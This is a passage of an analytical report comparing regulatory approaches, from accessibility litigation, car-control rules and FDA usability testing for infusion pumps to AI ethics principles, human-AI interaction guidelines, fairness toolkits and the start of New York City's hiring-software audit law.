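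The case against Auchan failed in Lille a month earlier, although the court found its site inaccessible and Auchan did not dispute this. The French law that implements the European act covers companies with a turnover above €2 million, while an older disability law covers those above €250 million. The judge applied the older threshold, and the subsidiary that runs Auchan's online shop fell below it. The associations have appealed. If the ruling stands, most online shops in France could be exempt from the duty, and a large retailer might avoid it by putting its website in a separate company.

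### Paperwork and repairs

Critics of liability say that it mainly produces paperwork and legal bills. Perry and Liegel (2023), in *Preserving Protections*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, describe ADA suits as a cottage industry and list false allegations among its abuses. There is good evidence for part of this criticism. Companies have paid for overlays that did not work, lawyers have sued the same companies repeatedly, and the Czech fines did not reward anyone for a better website. American judges may also be giving more weight to documents. Level Access reports that one retailer got a suit dismissed in 2026 partly because it could document ongoing accessibility work. If other judges follow, companies will have a reason to keep good records whatever the state of their sites, much as they did with grievance procedures.

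But a company's own paperwork can also be used against it. Carrefour's audit became the evidence against it, and German officials are questioning companies based on their own reports. This makes an honest statement more useful to the public than an employer's grievance procedure, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. Germany's authority has tried to counter this by counting cooperation in a company's favour.

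The case for liability rests on what companies had failed to do before they were sued. Domino's had no helpline before Robles sued. French law already bound the largest companies before 2025, yet Carrefour still had more than a quarter of the criteria to meet when the associations took it to court. Through a lawsuit, a company receives the request for accessibility that some mobile developers said they had never received, though it may respond with the cheapest measure that appears to comply. The quality of the response depends on what the plaintiffs can and will check.

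Several bills in Congress would require plaintiffs to warn a company and give it time to fix the problem before suing. This would spare small firms that never knew they had a problem and make suits over minor faults less profitable. But as Business Law Today notes, it could also leave barriers in place longer, because a company could safely do nothing until it received a warning. Italy and Austria also give companies a chance to make repairs before any punishment, but they have authorities that can open cases themselves, which the United States would lack.

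## Usability rules for car controls and medical devices

Accessibility lawsuits start after a product has failed someone, but a failure in car controls or medical devices can kill, so public bodies and testing organisations have tried to influence the design before anyone buys the product. The US road safety agency published voluntary guidelines, a European testing organisation now gives points for physical controls, and the US medical regulator asks for user tests before a company may sell a device.

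### Two seconds and twelve seconds

In April 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued guidelines for screens and other electronics built into cars. NHTSA (2013) called them "nonbinding, voluntary", and its *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* presents them as an aid to manufacturers. The main recommendation is that a task such as choosing a radio station should not require a driver to look away from the road for more than two seconds at a time or twelve seconds in total (Autoblog, 2013). At 110 km/h a car covers about 61 metres in two seconds and 367 metres in twelve.

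NHTSA also recommended that some functions, including typing text messages and watching videos, work only when the car is in park. A summary of the 2012 proposal by the U.S. Department of Transportation lists further advice, such as letting the driver keep one hand on the wheel and limiting unnecessary visual information.

The time limits come with a test. Twenty-four people of different ages do the task in a driving simulator while equipment records where they look. At least 21 of them have to meet three conditions:

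- No more than 15% of their glances away from the road last longer than two seconds.
- Their average glance lasts two seconds or less.
- All their glances together last twelve seconds or less.

A participant who looks away eight times, three of them for more than two seconds, fails the first condition even if the glances total only nine seconds. Carmakers can instead give participants goggles that open for a second and a half, then close for a second and a half, and measure how much viewing time they need to finish the task.

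These limits are nearly as precise as WCAG's contrast rule, so carmakers could tell what NHTSA wanted. But companies faced no penalty for ignoring them, and buyers in a showroom couldn't tell whether a car met them. American carmakers also had their own guidelines, which allowed drivers to look away from the road for 20 seconds per task. In December 2016, NHTSA (2016) proposed its second set of guidelines, again nonbinding, for phones and other portable devices.

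### What carmakers built after 2013

In 2017 researchers at the University of Utah, working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, tested 30 new cars on the road. They measured how much attention drivers needed to make calls, send messages, tune the radio and program the navigation. They rated the demand on the driver as high or very high in 23 cars, moderate in seven and low in none. Programming a destination took 40 seconds on average.

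Those 40 seconds include time when the driver was looking at the road, so they don't directly show a breach of the twelve-second limit. The study also had no matching set of cars from before 2013, and manufacturers had settled much of a 2017 car's design several years earlier. The study is decent evidence that demanding systems were still common in cars four years after the guidelines came out, but it cannot show how much worse those systems would have been without the guidelines.

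Carmakers were meanwhile moving more functions from buttons to touchscreens. In 2022 the Swedish magazine *Vi Bilägare* timed drivers on a few everyday tasks at 110 km/h in eleven modern cars and a 2005 Volvo V70, after letting them get to know each car. Drivers needed 10 seconds in the Volvo, which had buttons, and almost 45 in the slowest modern car, which travelled nearly 1.4 kilometres in that time. A magazine test with a handful of tasks can't rank cars precisely, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due only to the test's limits.

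Cost was probably one reason for the change. The Drive's *Good News* points out that physical controls cost carmakers money, and heise online's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions* likewise suggests that cost savings were a more likely reason than design fashion. To follow NHTSA's guidelines, companies had to spend money on something that buyers could not see and competitors did not have to match.

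### Euro NCAP's rules for buttons

Euro NCAP is a private organisation that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. According to CleanTechnica's *European Safety Testers Will Require Buttons For Top Safety Ratings* (2024), no law obliges carmakers to take part or to do well, but they do so because a good score helps sell cars. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reports that many carmakers openly resisted independent crash tests when the organisation began in 1996, calling its demands impractical and unaffordable.

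By March 2024 Euro NCAP had announced that it would also rate controls. Its technical director, Richard Schram, told Auto Express (*Touchscreen backlash?*) that Euro NCAP would reward physical, easy-to-use controls for features such as wipers and indicators. The rules took effect in January 2026. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards up to five points for controls, half for driving functions and half for comfort and infotainment.

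| Group | Points | Must have a physical control | May use a touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic driving | 1 | Indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, horn, emergency call | Nothing |
| Vision | 0.5 | Manual wipers and washers | Front demister and mirrors, if always accessible; automatic wiper settings |
| Lights | 0.5 | Full beam | Fog lights, if always accessible; low beam |
| Driver assistance | 0.5 | Setting the speed | Switching the assistance on or off, if always accessible |
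| Comfort and infotainment | 2.5 | Nothing | Temperature and volume, if always accessible; seat heating |

News reports usually list the wipers among the five basic functions, but Euro NCAP scores them under vision and counts the gear selector as the fifth basic function.

Under the protocol, a physical control must move when pressed and be in an expected place, and the driver must be able to find it by touch with little or no looking. A carmaker may propose a control without moving parts if it meets the other requirements and always responds, including to fingers that are cold, oily or in gloves. Euro NCAP's secretariat decides whether to accept it. A touchscreen control that must always be accessible can sit, for example, in a fixed bar at the bottom of the screen, and its target area must measure at least 10 by 10 millimetres. Menus may go at most two steps from the home screen.

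The manufacturer gives a test laboratory a file on where each control is and how it works. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Controls Test Procedure* (2025), the laboratory examines the car in its factory settings, so a shortcut that the owner could set up on the screen does not count.

A car earns a group's points only if every function in the group passes. Suppose a carmaker provides physical controls for the indicators, gears, horn and emergency call, but uses a large icon that never leaves the screen for the hazard lights. The car gets no points for basic driving. The company has a strong reason to fix the hazard light control, but if it doesn't, the car would lose no more points if the gear selector moved to the screen too.

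Euro NCAP chose the functions by how urgently a driver needs them. Many drivers complain most about climate controls, but Euro NCAP does not consider climate and audio controls "time critical" (Jervis, 2026, *They’re annoying, but car touchscreen controls won’t be banned*). So a car can earn full points with its temperature setting on a screen, although drivers change the temperature far more often than they press the emergency call button.

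### Five stars without the buttons

Euro NCAP scores cars out of 100 in each of four areas, and a car needs a minimum score in each to reach a given number of stars (Euro NCAP, 2025). Controls are scored under Safe Driving. The table combines the driving-control scores in iMagazine's *Fizyczne przyciski wracają do łask. Euro NCAP punktuje obsługę kluczowych funkcji* (2026) with Euro NCAP's own results for the same cars.

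| Car | Driving controls | Safe Driving | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW iX3 | 100% | 73% | 5 |
| ZEEKR 7GT | 20% | 79% | 5 |
| AION UT | 20% | 66% | 5 |
| Leapmotor B05 | 0% | 66% | 5 |

The percentages seem to refer to the 2.5 points for driving functions. If so, a car that scores 20% has passed one of the three half-point groups and failed the other two as well as basic driving. The ZEEKR therefore lost two points out of 100, but it still finished six points ahead of the BMW in Safe Driving because it did better elsewhere.

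Driver monitoring, which detects when the driver is distracted, drowsy or asleep, is worth 25 points, while controls are worth five. Some of those 25 points are for warning a driver who looks at the central screen for too long. A carmaker can therefore put the controls on the screen, install a camera system that warns drivers who look at it too long, and gain more points than it loses. Five points is also small next to the 14 that an optional pack of safety technology added to the CUPRA Raval's Safe Driving score, according to Euro NCAP (2026).

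The XPENG X9, a Chinese van, got five stars from Euro NCAP with a score of 20% for its controls. *Euro NCAP*, a summary by the European Transport Safety Council, had presented physical controls as a condition of a top rating, and The Drive expected the same. Points for controls can decide a rating only when a car is within five points of a threshold.

A weak incentive may still have had some effect, because carmakers knew about it long before the first results. In March 2025, a year after the plan became public, Volkswagen said it would bring physical buttons back and promised to "never, ever make this mistake anymore" (Lee, 2025, *Volkswagen to reintroduce physical buttons*). Critics had attacked the touch controls in Audi's earlier cars, but its new Q7 scored 100% for driving controls. Euro NCAP's programme director, Aled Williams, welcomed the decision by Audi and Kia to apply common sense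 (Auto24, 2026, *Чому Euro NCAP почав жорстко карати за сенсорні екрани в авто*).

But Volkswagen's customers had complained about its touch controls for years, and Euro NCAP says it introduced the rules partly because of consumer feedback, so both changes could have the same cause. BMW and Audi also responded very differently from ZEEKR, AION, XPENG and Leapmotor to the same rules, which suggests that the points are not the main explanation. This is not simply a difference between European and Chinese engineers, since the GEELY E2 scored 80% for its controls. Customers' tastes in a company's home market and the age of its dashboard design probably matter more than two points out of 100.

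Ratings do have practical advantages over NHTSA's text. Euro NCAP plans to revise its protocols every three years, so it can increase the points available if carmakers keep ignoring them. It also publishes results by name, so journalists can compare cars within days. However, carmakers have to pay for the extra parts, and they pass the cost on to buyers. A star rating also combines so much into one number that someone who buys a five-star car for its safety may find that the hazard light control is on the screen.

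### China's draft standard

In August 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft national standard that would require physical controls for 19 functions, including indicators, hazard lights, wipers and gears, according to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026). It would apply to all newly made vehicles, with a planned start date of July 2027. heise online reports that the list also includes window lifts, windscreen heating and driver assistance, and that the draft sets a minimum size of one centimetre for the controls.

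Under a binding rule, ZEEKR could not make up for a missing hazard light switch with a better camera, as it can under Euro NCAP, and no company would have to worry that its competitors were saving money by leaving out buttons. If the ministry adopts the draft, Chinese carmakers will probably also sell cars with buttons in Europe, since making two dashboards costs more than making one. The European scores of Chinese cars could then rise sharply in 2027 and 2028 with little influence from Euro NCAP. The drawback is that a company in China might have to wait for the ministry to amend the standard's fixed list before it could use a new kind of control, whereas Euro NCAP's secretariat can accept one on its merits.

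### User tests before a medical device goes on sale

A company that wants to sell a medical device of moderate or high risk in the United States usually needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve it first. The FDA's main advice on usability, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), is nonbinding, like NHTSA's limits. But an FDA reviewer who finds the usability evidence inadequate can ask for more, and the company cannot sell the device in the meantime.

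The international standard IEC 62366-1, first published in 2015, describes a similar process. It requires a manufacturer to work out how people could misuse a device by mistake, design against the dangerous mistakes, test the result with users and keep a file of the evidence. It contains no rule about button size. The FDA recognises the standard, so a company can do most of the work for several markets at once.

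The infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, shows why the process concentrates on a few tasks. In 2006 a cancer patient in Edmonton, Canada, died after a pump delivered four days' worth of chemotherapy in four hours. The label on the bag gave both a daily amount, 28.8 millilitres, and an hourly rate, 1.2 millilitres. The nurse should have entered the hourly rate but entered the daily amount. A second nurse checked the settings and missed the error.

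For a new pump, the FDA's process would deal with that mistake as follows:

1. The company describes who will use the pump, where, and what has gone wrong with similar pumps. The Edmonton death belongs on this list.
2. It identifies the critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake or an omission could cause serious harm. Setting the rate is one of them, and adjusting the brightness of the screen probably isn't.
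3. It tries out early versions with nurses and changes the design. The pump could show that the bag will be empty in four hours, or refuse a rate above the limit for that drug. The FDA prefers such changes to a warning in the manual, which depends on somebody reading it.
4. It tests the final design with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, in conditions close to real ones and with the training they would normally get. If patients will also use the pump at home, they need a group of their own.
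5. It examines every error and near miss on a critical task and asks the participants what happened. There is no pass mark. If one nurse in 15 enters the daily amount, the company has to find out why and either change the design or justify leaving it as it is.
6. It sends the FDA a report with its application.

Step 5, the user test, is the biggest difference from an accessibility audit, which compares a website with fixed criteria. The test is based on what people do with the pump, so it can reveal faults that no list contains. But the company chooses the tasks, runs the test or pays someone to run it, and interprets the errors. The FDA's reviewers mostly see the company's account of those errors.

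A test with 15 people can also miss rare mistakes. By the formula used for heuristic evaluation, if one nurse in ten makes a certain mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If one in a hundred makes it, the chance is 14%. Hospitals set up infusions so often that the rarer mistake would still harm many patients, and the company may have to find it by analysis or from reports after the pump is on sale.

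### Pumps after review

Requiring review does not help much if the reviewers ask too little about usability. Infusion pumps in the United States already needed FDA clearance in the 2000s. Yet from 2005 to 2009 the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them, including deaths, and companies issued 87 recalls. Many of the problems were mechanical or electrical, and a report does not prove that the pump was at fault. But the FDA also found design faults that user tests should catch, such as screens that left it unclear which units to enter. Some pumps registered a single key press twice, which could turn a rate of 10 into 100.

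In 2010 the FDA responded by asking pump makers for more evidence before clearance, including tests with users. Comparing the number of reports before and after this change would not be a good test of it, because hospitals report more when a problem is in the news and old pumps stay in use for years.

Evidence is mixed on smart pumps, one of the most popular design changes. These pumps store dose limits for a library of drugs and warn the nurse when a rate falls outside them. In a controlled trial in heart surgery patients, which Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues published in 2005, the warnings did not significantly reduce serious medication errors. This was partly because the pumps let nurses bypass the library, and they often did. A test in a mock ward could easily miss this, because nurses who know they are being watched have less reason to take shortcuts than nurses with six patients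 waiting.

Review before sale also costs far more than a rating. The company has to recruit nurses, build a realistic setting and repeat the test if it changes the design, all before it earns anything from the pump. Companies have a reason to hold back small improvements and release them together, since a change to the interface can mean more testing and another application. Delay can harm patients. The American manufacturer BD stopped most shipments of its widely used Alaris pump in early 2020 after software faults, and did not get clearance for an update until July 2023. In the meantime hospitals went on using the Alaris pumps they already had.

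Those costs give the FDA's recommendations more force than NHTSA's ever had. A pump maker that ignores them risks years without sales, while ZEEKR lost two points from Euro NCAP and kept its five stars. Hospitals can add pressure through purchasing rules, as federal agencies can with accessible software, but few hospitals could afford to repeat the tests. A similar review for every new dashboard would be hard to justify, because carmakers update their screens by software several times a year. It would be cheaper for Euro NCAP to make the basic driving controls a condition of the fifth star, as many people thought it already had.

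## AI ethics codes and guidelines in the hands of developers

Since about 2016, governments, companies and charities have published a great many AI ethics principles. But a company that promises fair and transparent AI and breaks that promise usually risks only bad publicity, unlike a pump maker that ignores the FDA.

Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, traces AI ethics principles to a set of robotics principles from a British research council in 2010, though many scholars credit a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California with starting the recent wave. By 2018 there were so many lists of principles that *AI4People*, a proposed ethical framework, combined existing ones instead of starting from scratch.

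In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues counted 84 AI ethics documents. *Politics by Automatic Means?* reports that they found 11 principles, but only five appeared in most of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. A later inventory by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch lists 173 sets of principles. These include 115 recommendations and 44 voluntary commitments, but only eight binding agreements.

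### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned that the agreement between lists of AI ethics principles was shallower than it looked. Most resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect people's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and treat people justly. But medicine has institutions that enforce those principles, and AI development mostly doesn't.

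| | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and duties | Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a duty to put patients' interests first | Companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders |
| History and norms | Detailed codes, which the profession has revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study | Short, general codes for people from many different fields |
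| Ways to apply principles | Ethics committees, professional boards and past cases | Methods that researchers have mostly tried in universities |
| Accountability | A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit or lose the licence to practise | A professional body can expel a member, who can go on working |

Without ways to apply principles, a word such as "fair" can hide a disagreement. Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. If the bank could identify these people perfectly and lent only to them, everyone who would repay would get a loan, but the approval rates would be 60% and 40%. If it instead approved 50 people from each group, the rates would be equal, but it would turn away ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would not. The first policy satisfies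 what researchers call equality of opportunity, and the second satisfies demographic parity. The bank could truthfully publish the principle "our lending is fair" under either policy.

Mittelstadt also pointed out that signing up to principles costs a company nothing, can improve its reputation immediately and gives governments a reason not to regulate. This encourages symbolic compliance, although a company may sign sincerely and then find that nobody knows how to apply the principles. He recommended binding oversight, research on real products inside companies, and licences for developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) similarly proposes a professional code modelled on medicine's, because AI may affect society as much as medicine does. A licence would give developers something to lose, but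 Mittelstadt noted that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had led to little.

### Replies to Mittelstadt

One reply, *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, defends the use of medical principles outside medicine. It points out that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who formulated the four principles, took them from common morality, the basic norms that hold in every area of life. Respect for autonomy therefore applies to an app that recommends videos as well as to a surgeon. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principles are irrelevant to AI, but Mittelstadt's main complaint was that nothing makes developers follow them.

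*Embedded ethics* accepts the four differences but argues that they matter less for medical AI, where developers can draw on medicine's values. It proposes making ethics part of the development process. That could help a team whose software reads X-rays, but a team that builds hiring software has no equally strong profession to draw on.

Other defenders of principles expect them to work slowly, by changing what a profession regards as normal. Doctors used to assume that they knew best, but they came to see informed consent as part of good care after medical ethics adopted respect for autonomy. A doctor who believes in informed consent will explain a treatment more carefully than one who only wants a signature. On this view, AI principles prepare developers to take later laws seriously. The European Union published AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and proposed its AI Act in 2021, though it might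 have legislated without them.

Yilma doubts that AI principles can change much if companies alone decide what to do with them. He compares the principles with the "Internet bills of rights" that campaigners and governments wrote in large numbers after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. Interest in those documents faded within a few years, and Yilma expects the same to happen to AI principles unless some institution keeps clarifying them and building support for them.

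Medicine is also a less reassuring model than Mittelstadt's comparison suggests. The American doctors in the 1996 vaccination survey had licences, professional boards and direct contact with patients, yet most did not follow even a specific recommendation on hepatitis B. With all four of medicine's advantages, practice may still differ widely from written guidance.

### The ACM code experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional body in computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and revised it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code of ethics affects developers' decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

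Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then answered the same 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

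McNamara and colleagues took most of the dilemmas from questions that programmers had posted online, and preferred those that people in a trial had disagreed on, because easy choices don't require a code. They based two on famous scandals. One, based on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, let participants choose between taking company data home on a personal drive and staying late at the office. The other was based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests.

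| Share who chose the questionable action | Read the code | Did not read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Students: take the data home | 0% | 3% |
| Professionals: take the data home | 10% | 11% |
| Students: build software that cheats a test | 17% | 21% |
| Professionals: build software that cheats a test | 43% | 38% |

Neither the students nor the professionals showed a statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company.

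This result is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. The study was too small to detect moderate effects. When a dilemma splits people about evenly, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 27 percentage points among the professionals or 35 among the students, and correcting for the 11 dilemmas tested makes these thresholds higher. The comparison group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study compared a detailed text with a general one. Participants reported what they would do without facing a manager, a deadline or a penalty.

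The code may not have been suited to the test either. An article in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, describes it as aspirational guidance that supports deliberation, not rules to follow unthinkingly. Such guidance might change how a developer argues in a meeting without changing which of two options they choose in a questionnaire.

The experiment shows that reading a code is unlikely, on its own, to change decisions much. Mittelstadt cites an analysis of many earlier studies that similarly found that the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, while codes that organisations enforced and made part of their culture did have an effect.

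McNamara and colleagues also noticed that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). A story about real consequences may influence people more than a principle does, or students who follow the news may already be more cautious. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 40% of them were willing to build the software.

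Recognising the wrongdoing was not enough at Volkswagen, where engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) notes that many ethical questions, such as whether to build a tool at all, are business decisions that developers don't make. Mittelstadt likewise wanted AI ethics to focus more on organisations and less on the failings of individual developers.

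### Microsoft's guidelines for AI products

Some guidelines for AI are much closer to Nielsen's heuristics than to a code of ethics. Microsoft's researchers wrote 18 for the parts of AI products that users see, because AI features often break older usability rules. A search engine that personalises its results, for example, is inconsistent by design. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, describe how they made and tested the set:

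1. They collected 168 candidate guidelines from companies, articles and research papers, and grouped them into 35 ideas. They dropped ideas that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific or not particular to AI, which left 20.
2. Eleven of the team spent an hour each looking for examples of the 20 guidelines in 13 products. They merged or dropped those that they could hardly ever observe, and split those that contained "and", so that a designer could tell whether a product followed each one. This produced a list of 18.
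3. They asked 49 practitioners, most of them designers and researchers, to look for cases where 20 popular products followed or broke each guideline.
4. They reworded nine guidelines that had confused people, and 11 experts compared the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

The changes made the guidelines more concrete. "Set appropriate expectations" became two guidelines, "Make clear what the system can do" and "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". Five of the 11 experts still found these two somewhat hard to tell apart.

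The practitioners found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. These figures don't show how often products break the guidelines, because the practitioners were looking for examples of both. They found many more violations of some guidelines than of others. Products often broke "Make clear why the system did what it did", despite a great deal of research on how to explain AI. Users of a music app, for instance, could not find out why it had recommended a song.

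The practitioners rated the guidelines on social norms and social biases as the least clear. One said a navigation app could not be biased, while another noticed that the same kind of app assumed everyone walks at a healthy person's speed. One saw no possible bias in a voice assistant, but another objected that its default voice was female, like a stereotypical secretary's. These two guidelines are the closest to the ethics principles, and the results of checking them depend heavily on who does it. Amershi and colleagues suggested using a more diverse group of evaluators.

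Amershi and colleagues also left out rules that a designer cannot see in an interface, such as advice that a system should be especially conservative at first. This makes the 18 guidelines easier to check, but they acknowledge that a product can follow all of them and still harm people.

Google and Apple published guidelines for AI products within weeks of Microsoft. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted 113 from Google and 59 from Apple, and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and tested its set. Just seven of the nearly 200 guidelines concerned fairness, and many of those were vague. Wright and colleagues called many of the guidelines aspirational and wanted research on whether the companies follow them. The 49 practitioners tested products from before Microsoft published its list, so repeating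 their tests on newer versions would be one way to find out.

### Products that follow a guideline and products that break it

Microsoft's researchers next worked with Tianyi Li of Purdue University to find out whether users care about the guidelines. For *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran a separate online experiment on each of the 18 guidelines. Participants read descriptions of two fictional products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline, then said which they would prefer to use.

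Two of the experiments failed because participants did not see the intended difference. One product had offered "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like", and 37% of participants could not tell the two descriptions apart. The other 16 experiments had 1,043 participants who passed an attention check, and 87% of them preferred the product that followed the guideline. These five experiments give an idea of the descriptions:

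| Guideline | Product that follows it | Product that breaks it | Share who preferred the product that follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigate social biases | An image search for doctors and chief executives shows people of different genders and skin tones | The search shows no women or people of colour | 94% |
| Make clear what the system can do | A speaking coach lists what it will comment on, such as speed and filler words | The coach promises to improve the user's style | 86% |
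| Time services based on context | An e-mail program holds back notifications while the user is busy | Notifications appear as messages arrive | 81% |
| Match relevant social norms | A writing tool suggests "Consider using..." | The tool announces "You made a mistake" | 74% |
| Show contextually relevant information | A text editor explains acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | The editor always uses a standard dictionary list | 61% |

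Li and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the guidelines, because each experiment described a different product. The objections are more informative than the figures. Some people preferred the standard list of acronyms because they wanted to see every definition. Others worried about what the smarter editor had read to find its answers, and some liked the blunt writing tool because it sounded confident. A guideline can be right on average and still need exceptions, as Smith and Mosier had said of theirs.

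The experiments are decent evidence that people like the ideas behind the guidelines, but weaker evidence that following them improves real products. The participants never used the products. They were paid online workers who felt more positive about AI than the American public does. The researchers, two of whom had helped to write the guidelines, chose scenarios that would bring out each guideline's effect. Although 86% of participants preferred the coach that listed what it did, its ratings for trust, usefulness and similar qualities were not significantly higher.

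An unplanned finding in the study helps to explain why practitioners struggled with the guideline on bias. When Li and colleagues asked whether the image search "mitigates undesirable and unfair stereotypes and biases", only 34% of participants gave answers that matched the intended difference between the two products. When asked to describe the difference in their own words, 97% did so correctly. People recognised bias easily, but the guideline's wording confused them. Williges and Reaux had found a similar problem with abstract guidelines decades earlier.

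Averages can also hide differences between users. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the answers of 1,016 participants according to how they approach technology, such as whether they avoid risks or like to learn by tinkering. They found 112 patterns that the averages had hidden. With so many comparisons, some patterns will have appeared by chance, but the results still give designers a reason to test a feature with cautious users as well as enthusiasts.

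### Guidelines in mixed teams

Microsoft offered its guidelines as a poster and a deck of printable cards, according to its *How to better design AI*. A card can remind a designer to tell users how often a system makes mistakes, but the designer has to get the error rate from the engineers, who may not have measured it in a form that is meaningful to users.

For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), Subramonyam, Im and colleagues collected 280 recommendations from Microsoft, Google, Apple and others, and used them to plan interviews with 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. In ordinary software development, designers specify how a program should behave and engineers build it. This division of labour saves time because neither group needs to know much about the other's work.

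The usual division of work between designers and engineers fails for a program that turns e-mails into items on a to-do list. The designer has to know what kinds of e-mail the model misreads to decide when the program should ask before adding a task. The engineers have to know what users regard as a task, or they will train the model on the wrong examples. A single developer can fix pale grey hint text, but many of the guidelines concern the data, the model and the interface at once, and nobody on a conventional team controls all three.

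The interviews showed that AI projects rarely began with users' needs. Designers usually had to find a use for something the model could already do, the reverse of what Gould and Lewis had recommended in 1985. The more successful teams waited until late to finalize the design and shared rough documents and prototypes that exposed technical details engineers normally keep to themselves. Subramonyam and colleagues call these "leaky abstractions". Teams had mostly improvised them, and 21 interviews can't show how common the practice is or how much it improved the products.

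### Fairness toolkits and checklists

Many organisations have tried to turn AI ethics principles into tools. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) reports 613 such tools on a list kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They include software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which measure whether a model treats some groups worse than others.

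Interface toolkits supply buttons and forms with design decisions already built in, but fairness toolkits help developers measure fairness without setting a default. A fairness toolkit could show a bank its approval rates and how many good borrowers it had refused in each group, but someone at the bank would still have to decide which difference to remove.

Fairness toolkits leave a lot to the person using them. Constantinides and colleagues report Balayn and colleagues' finding that experienced developers went beyond what the toolkits offered, while less experienced developers typically used only a few of the measures and methods. Beginners, who most need guidance, may therefore treat fairness as whatever the tool calculates.

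Deng and colleagues found that toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 lacked standard guidance on explaining fairness problems to colleagues without technical training, and designers made their own prototypes to do it. Those colleagues often have to be part of the decision, because choosing between the bank's two kinds of fairness is a policy question. But research on data science teams found that non-technical staff are most involved at the beginning and end of a project, while technical staff handle the data and the model in between. The team may therefore choose a measure of fairness without the people who should debate it.

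Constantinides and colleagues also cite evidence that organisations give little support for bridging this gap, so individual employees take on the work of explaining each side to the other. This work is easy to drop when a deadline approaches. Mittelstadt had similarly predicted that consulting the people a system affects, or adding an ethicist to the team, would take time and money, and that companies might abandon such measures when they conflict with commercial aims.

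Checklists and decks of cards are cheaper and easier for non-specialists to use. With one set of question cards, people in a meeting take turns with the cards so that everyone gets to speak. But few of these aids are connected to current law, and they go out of date quickly. Mittelstadt notes that professionals often treat codes of ethics as a formality, and developers can do the same with checklists.

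Constantinides and colleagues tried to improve on existing AI ethics guidelines with 22 of their own, which they drew from 17 research papers and checked against the EU's AI Act and international standards. Ten AI researchers and engineers and four experts on standards helped to refine the list. The team then built the list into an interactive tool and tested the tool with 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company.

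The participants found the guidelines usable in their different jobs and said the guidelines prompted them to reflect on ethical questions early in a project. This is encouraging because systems are usually easier to change before they are built. But the study recorded the participants' opinions of the guidelines and did not track their decisions about products. To find out whether the guidelines changed anything, researchers would have to follow the participants' projects to release and compare them with similar projects whose teams never saw the guidelines.

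## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

Companies that use fairness toolkits decide what to measure and whether to disclose the results, but New York City makes both decisions for employers that let software choose between job applicants. Local Law 144, passed in November 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires an independent auditor to test such software every year for differences between the sexes and between racial groups, using a formula that the city prescribes. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

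### Which software the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Software meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

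Suppose two employers buy the same program, which scores CVs from 0 to 100. The first interviews everyone who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The second bases its decisions 30% on the score and 35% each on a recruiter's rating and a written test. It needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the other factors. This employer sets the weights itself and does not have to show them to anyone.

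An employer that is covered has three main duties:

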